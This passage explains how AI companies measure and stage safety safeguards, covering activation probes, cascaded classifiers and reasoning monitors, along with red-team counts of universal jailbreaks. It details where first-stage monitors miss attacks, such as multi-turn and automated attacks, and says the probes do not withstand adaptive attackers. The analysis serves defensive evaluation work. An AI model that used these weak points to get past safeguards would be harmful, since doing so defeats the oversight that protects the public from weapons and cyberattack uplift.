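A company's policy can also change its proactive rate, the share of content it finds before users do. In January 2025, Meta decided to wait for user reports more often before acting on less severe violations, and to require more confidence before removing content. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the proactive rate then fell in a range of policy areas, while prevalence stayed about the same for most types of violation.

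Prevalence is more informative, but it can change for several reasons. These are some of the changes that Meta reported in 2025 and 2026, including those in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) for the first half of 2026:

| Type of content | Latest quarter | Earlier prevalence | Latest prevalence | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullying, Facebook | Q1 2025 | 0.06–0.07% | 0.07–0.08% | More sharing of violating posts in March |
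| Graphic violence, Facebook | Q1 2025 | 0.06–0.07% | About 0.09% | More sharing, and efforts to reduce wrongful removals |
| Graphic violence, Facebook | Q4 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | 0.15–0.16% | Changes to automatic detection |
| Nudity, Instagram | Q4 2025 | 0.06–0.07% | 0.09–0.11% | Changes in how reviewers label samples |
| Nudity, Facebook | Q2 2026 | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% | Use of language models to close gaps in enforcement |
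| Graphic violence, Facebook | Q2 2026 | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

Only some of these changes reflect how well the filters worked. Prevalence rises if people post more violating content, even if the filters catch the same share of it. Nudity on Instagram only appeared to increase, because Meta had changed its reviewers' training and procedures.

A company's rules also affect prevalence, because content it no longer prohibits isn't counted. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, argues that Meta's steady figures for early 2025 are misleading because the company had relaxed its standards in January.

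Meta said in March 2026 that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools to help measure prevalence. These tools could make much larger samples affordable. A simple random sample would need more than a million labels to estimate a prevalence of 0.075% to within 0.005 percentage points. But if similar models both remove content and label the samples, they will probably make some of the same mistakes. The audit could then miss content that the filter also missed, making prevalence look lower than it is. Having people label part of each sample would help reveal these shared mistakes.

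Meta also reports precision, which averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so about one removal in twelve was a mistake. Precision is much easier to measure than recall, because a sample of a few thousand removed posts will contain hundreds of mistakes.

### What an audit cannot predict

Regular audits can quickly reveal that attackers have adapted. Suppose the operator in the running example audits 10,000 random cleared items a day, which would use all of stage two's spare capacity. The audit finds an average of 2.1 misses a day before the attackers adapt and 6.3 afterwards. An alarm that goes off at six or more misses would have about a 60% chance of detecting the change on the first day and would raise a false alarm about once every seven weeks.

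But an audit can only measure how the filter performed on items that people have already sent. Even if the operator checked every cleared item without error, the audit would show a recall of 76% until the attackers changed their disguise, and 38.4% from then on. The operator could not predict from the earlier figure how far recall would fall. In the spam experiment by Dalvi and colleagues, for example, a perfect audit of the original filter would have shown a recall of about 80% just before the simulated spammer's added words reduced it to zero.

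Testing on later data gives some indication of how well a filter copes with change. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues joined payments from pairs of non-consecutive months to create a sudden change halfway through. The share of checked cards that were fraudulent fell by 7.7% for their combined classifier and 12.5% for one that used only delayed labels. These falls reflect changes in customers' habits as well as in fraud, and the fraudsters in those months were not responding to either classifier.

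## What published tests of staged AI safeguards show

AI companies use cascades to stop their models from helping with things like biological weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind published tests of their cascades in January 2026, and OpenAI describes its own in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. The published cost figures are fairly precise, but there is much less evidence about how many harmful requests the first stages miss.

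### Activation probes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers called activations, which encode information about the text so far. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results and a constant to get a score, z. It then converts the score into a probability that the text is harmful:

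probability = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A probe reads activations that the model computes anyway, so the only extra work is the probe's own arithmetic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Google's Gemma 3 models. A probe that uses every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

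It is harder to train a probe to judge a response while the model is still writing it, because the training labels apply only to whole exchanges. If a harmful exchange and a harmless one start with the same innocent sentences, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead give the most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm, so it can rate the opening as harmless without a large penalty. They also average the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token can't trigger a flag. Each change reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, and using both reduced it most.

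One published test compared a probe on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with two separate classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to get harmful information. All three were set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. The probe stopped more attacks than the smaller classifier and almost as many as the larger one, which was about three times the size. About 1.4% of attacks got past the probe.

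Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier worked better than using either alone, and better than averaging the scores of the smaller and larger classifiers. The probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's scores than the smaller classifier's did, so the probe probably made more of its mistakes on different exchanges. The researchers chose the weights for each average using the test data, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights did almost as well.

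The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often. In the first stage of a cascade, these extra flags only make the second stage run more often.

### What Anthropic's cascades cost

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are language models trained on synthetic examples that follow a written set of rules, or constitution. Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The last-generation system used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's output. The second system replaced these with an exchange classifier, which reads the output together with the prompt. The other two systems were cascades:

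| System | Cost relative to last generation | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production version | 3.5% | 0.050% |

In the two-stage cascade, a small exchange classifier checks everything and escalates about 10% of traffic to a larger one. The first stage costs about a third as much per exchange as the second. If one run of the second stage costs 1, the average cost per exchange is

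1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433

The first stage accounts for 77% of the total (0.333/0.433), which matches the share Cunningham and colleagues report. Reducing escalations could therefore lower the total by at most 23%.

The two-stage cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Running the new second-stage classifier on everything would have reduced compute by a factor of three, so staging contributed a further factor of 1.8, somewhat less than the 2.3 that the rounded figures above imply.

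The production version uses a probe as its first stage and escalates about 5.5% of traffic. If the probe used no compute, the average compute per exchange would be 0.055, which is 7.9 times lower than 0.433. Cunningham and colleagues report a reduction of roughly eight times, so the probe seems to add almost no compute.

With a nearly free first stage, the total cost is almost proportional to the escalation rate:

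| Share escalated | Cost if stage one costs a third of stage two | Cost if stage one is nearly free |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.383 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.433 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.533 | 0.20 |

Doubling the escalation rate from 10% to 20% raises compute use by 23% in the first design and by 100% in the second. The second design still uses much less compute at every rate in the table, but a flood of suspicious-looking requests increases its compute use by a larger percentage.

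Raising the probe's threshold also saves money, but it can lower recall. On the test data, this kind of cascade stopped more attacks than the larger classifier alone, at about a hundredth of the cost, which implies an escalation rate of around 1%. Anthropic's production setting escalates at more than five times that rate, which may help it catch attacks unlike those in the test data.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, when Anthropic evaluated the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Out of a million exchanges, the probe would escalate about 55,000 and the cascade would refuse about 500. Cunningham and colleagues compare this rate with 0.38% for the original constitutional classifiers. But staging can't explain most of that improvement, because their own version of the previous-generation system refused only 0.073%. The production version also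 refused more traffic than the two-stage cascade.

### What the red-team counts support

Anthropic red-teamed the four systems by asking people to attack them and find weaknesses. Participants looked for universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a subject. They had eight target questions and could earn a maximum of $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answers more than five of the eight questions in at least half as much detail as an unguarded model would.

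The confidence intervals below are calculated from their counts, on the assumption that vulnerabilities are independent rare events (a Poisson model):

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 |
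| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 |

The production version has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on only one vulnerability, found in 198,000 queries. If campaigns of that size averaged 5.57 vulnerabilities, testers would still find one or none 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is therefore 5.57 per 198,000 queries, or 28.1 per million, which is higher than the last generation's measured rate.

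Two systems can differ in robustness even when their intervals overlap, so it is better to compare the counts directly. The last-generation and production systems had 14 vulnerabilities between them. The production system received 22% of the queries, so if both systems had the same true rate, we would expect it to have about three of the 14. It would have one or none about 15% of the time by chance. The same calculation gives 11% for the two-stage cascade and 25% for the exchange classifier, so no single new system is clearly better than the last generation.

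The evidence is stronger if the three newer systems are combined. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. If the two generations were equally robust, a difference at least this large in favour of the newer systems would occur by chance about 4.5% of the time. A two-sided test, which also counts equally large differences in the other direction, gives about 9%. This suggests that the newer systems are more robust as a group, but the evidence isn't conclusive.

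The counts are also too small to show whether staging reduced robustness. The two-stage cascade and the exchange classifier had almost identical rates, but the cascade's true rate could be anywhere from one-sixth to ten times the exchange classifier's. To have an 80% chance of detecting even a fall from 18.7 to 8.8 per million, Anthropic would need about two million queries for each system.

These intervals probably understate the uncertainty. One person may send thousands of similar queries while developing an attack, so the queries aren't independent. The systems also guarded different models. Before testing the cascades, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants example questions with grading criteria, and shifted the rewards towards attacks that answered more questions. Any of these changes could have affected the number of vulnerabilities found.

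Four attacks on the last-generation system and one on the exchange classifier got answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail. No attack in the bounty programme did so against either cascade. However, expert red-teamers outside the programme used substantial effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version. The programme had found none in 569,000 queries to that version, so finding none in 198,000 queries to the production version is weak evidence that none exist.

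Cunningham and colleagues also found that infrastructure bugs could work as jailbreaks, even if the classifiers were sound. Testing each classifier separately would miss these failures, which is a good reason to red-team the whole system despite the small counts.

### Google DeepMind's two thresholds

The first stages of Anthropic's cascades can clear an exchange or escalate it, but can't block it alone. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested a cascade in which the probe can make either decision. It checks prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, for attempts to get help with cyberattacks. The rule uses two thresholds:

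- If the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, the cascade classifies the prompt as harmless.
- If the score is at or above the upper threshold, the cascade classifies the prompt as harmful.
- If the score is between the two, a language model decides.

Wald's sequential test also has two thresholds, but when the result falls between them, it gathers more evidence of the same kind. This cascade switches to a different classifier, a language model, whose verdict replaces the probe's. Anthropic's production version instead uses a weighted average as the final score, with 55% of the weight on the probe and 45% on the second-stage classifier.

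Letting the probe block prompts by itself avoids running the second stage on obvious attacks, but the upper threshold then has to be strict. Kramár and colleagues' selected probe, used alone with a single threshold, flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. Blocking all of these would mean refusing about 7,000 harmless prompts per million, compared with about 500 refusals of any kind per million in Anthropic's production version.

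The probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, had different strengths:

| Type of prompt | Error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, short | Flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary, very long | Flagged | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless but about security, short | Flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Attacks, short | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | Missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
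| Attacks over several turns | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | Missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks from automated red-teaming | Missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

A probe's design can greatly affect how well it detects attacks in prompts that differ from its training data. A simple linear probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts. The selected probe missed only 3%, although it was also trained only on short prompts. It uses the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens, so a long stretch of harmless text can't dilute the score of a harmful passage. Measuring recall only on short prompts would not have revealed the simple probe's failure.

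Kramár and colleagues combine errors into one score that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. By this measure, sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave better results than using either classifier alone. This is possible because each classifier does better on some kinds of prompt.

They also report that a cascade can beat Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. If the probe costs almost nothing and every prompt costs the same to check, sending 8% of prompts to Flash should cost about one-twelfth as much as sending all of them. A cost of one-fiftieth would mean sending about 2%. The two results therefore probably come from different threshold settings, though they could also agree if the prompts sent to Flash were much shorter than average.

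The confidence intervals for most settings overlap, and Kramár and colleagues identified the best-performing settings from the test results. Their test data also contain a much higher proportion of attacks than ordinary traffic does, so a live service could escalate a quite different share of prompts.

Findings by Kramár and colleagues informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini, but the researchers state that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. The cascade needs much less compute to detect the kinds of attack in the test sets, but the tests don't show that it would withstand an attacker who keeps looking for new ones.

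### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

OpenAI's first stage has an easier task than the other two companies' probes. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), fast classifiers determine whether a message concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, they escalate it to a specially trained reasoning model, which compares the content with a list of threats and blocks high-risk responses.

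A topic filter can escalate both a student's question about viruses and a dangerous one, so it doesn't have to tell them apart. This should make high recall easier to achieve, but the second stage then has to check many harmless conversations. In its technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, a related model, OpenAI explains that it uses smaller classifiers to choose which content the reasoning model checks, because running that model on everything can take too much time and computation.

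OpenAI added activation classifiers for the two most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models. A message goes to the reasoning model if either the activation classifiers or the older topic classifiers flag it. Adding a classifier this way can't lower the first stage's recall, but it can increase escalations. Activation classifiers can also pause a response while a separate check determines whether it is harmful. OpenAI trains them separately for each model because activation patterns differ.

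The card gives these recall figures for the two tiers together:

| Subject | Prompts | Responses | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

If "overall" means that the monitor caught either the prompt or the response, it missed about four times as many cases as it would have if its errors on the two were independent. In biology, it missed 5.2% of cases, compared with the 1.3% (0.123 × 0.103) expected from independent errors. In cybersecurity, it missed 19.4%, compared with an expected 5.1%.

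The first tier's recall on these examples must have been at least as high as the overall figures, 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity, because a case can't be caught unless the first tier escalates it. But the overall figures don't show which tier missed the remaining cases, and so which one OpenAI would need to improve.

OpenAI built the evaluation set from difficult production cases, conversations found by its investigators, and synthetic examples. Because the set is deliberately difficult, it could understate recall on typical harmful traffic. But verification bias could inflate measured recall, because the production cases can include only conversations that a person or system had already identified.

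OpenAI also tested the safeguards with automated red-teaming. With blocking switched off, the best universal jailbreak it found let GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in the family, complete 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark. The safeguards reduced this to 10.0%, and further changes reduced it to zero, though only for this attack, which OpenAI already knew about. The UK AI Security Institute, which had more access to the safeguards than real attackers would, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing.

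OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two months later, describes the same two-tier monitor for a more capable model. It also reports a test of the safeguarded system by SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra answered 95.3% of harmless requests, compared with 99% for Sol. These figures include the model's own refusals, so they measure the combined effect of its training and the monitor.

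### What a first-stage miss means

In all three designs, the first stage can clear content without the second stage seeing it. The consequences of a miss differ because the designs check different things:

| | Anthropic's production version | Google DeepMind's tested cascade | OpenAI's monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the first stage looks for | Harmful exchanges | Harmful prompts | Sensitive subjects |
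| Can the first stage block alone? | No | Yes | No |
| Another chance after an early miss | Later in the response | None in this cascade | When it scans the response or later messages |
| Main published measurements | Cost, refusals and red-team results | Error rates on test sets | Recall of both tiers on a constructed set |

Anthropic's probe keeps scoring the exchange while the model writes, so a harmless score at the beginning isn't final. OpenAI's monitor also scans both prompts and responses. In Google DeepMind's tests, the cascade checks only the prompt, so if the probe is confidently wrong, the cascade does no further checks. The model may still refuse, and a live service may have other safeguards.

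A model's own refusals can stop many attacks. Without the monitor, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0% of a fixed set of adversarial cybersecurity prompts, and Astra refused 91.5%. Sol's lower score was partly expected because many of the prompts came from attackers trained to defeat earlier models. For biology, OpenAI trains its models to refuse separately from training its classifiers, to make their errors less correlated. A first-stage miss is less serious if the model would probably have refused anyway, but the published figures don't show how often both layers fail on the same request.

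None of these measurements gives first-stage recall on real traffic. Anthropic's 5.5% escalation rate and 0.05% refusal rate come from real traffic, but neither would change much if the probe cleared more harmful exchanges. OpenAI's recall figures and Google DeepMind's miss rates come from examples the companies collected or generated. Anthropic set the first-stage threshold in its two-stage cascade to flag the vast majority of its internal red-team examples, which again measures recall only on known attacks.

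A random audit would provide some of the missing evidence for a modest amount of extra compute. In Anthropic's production version, the probe clears about 945,000 of every million exchanges. Running the second stage on a random 1% of these would add 9,450 runs to the existing 55,000, an increase of 17%. The safeguards would still use about 4% as much compute as the previous-generation system.

Such an audit would need a lot of traffic to be informative. Suppose that in a million exchanges, all 500 refusals are correct and the probe clears another 56 harmful exchanges that the second stage would have caught. The probe's recall on harmful exchanges that the second stage can recognise would then be 90%. A 1% audit would find about one miss per 1.8 million exchanges, or about 56 per 100 million. A large AI service could probably collect 100 million exchanges.
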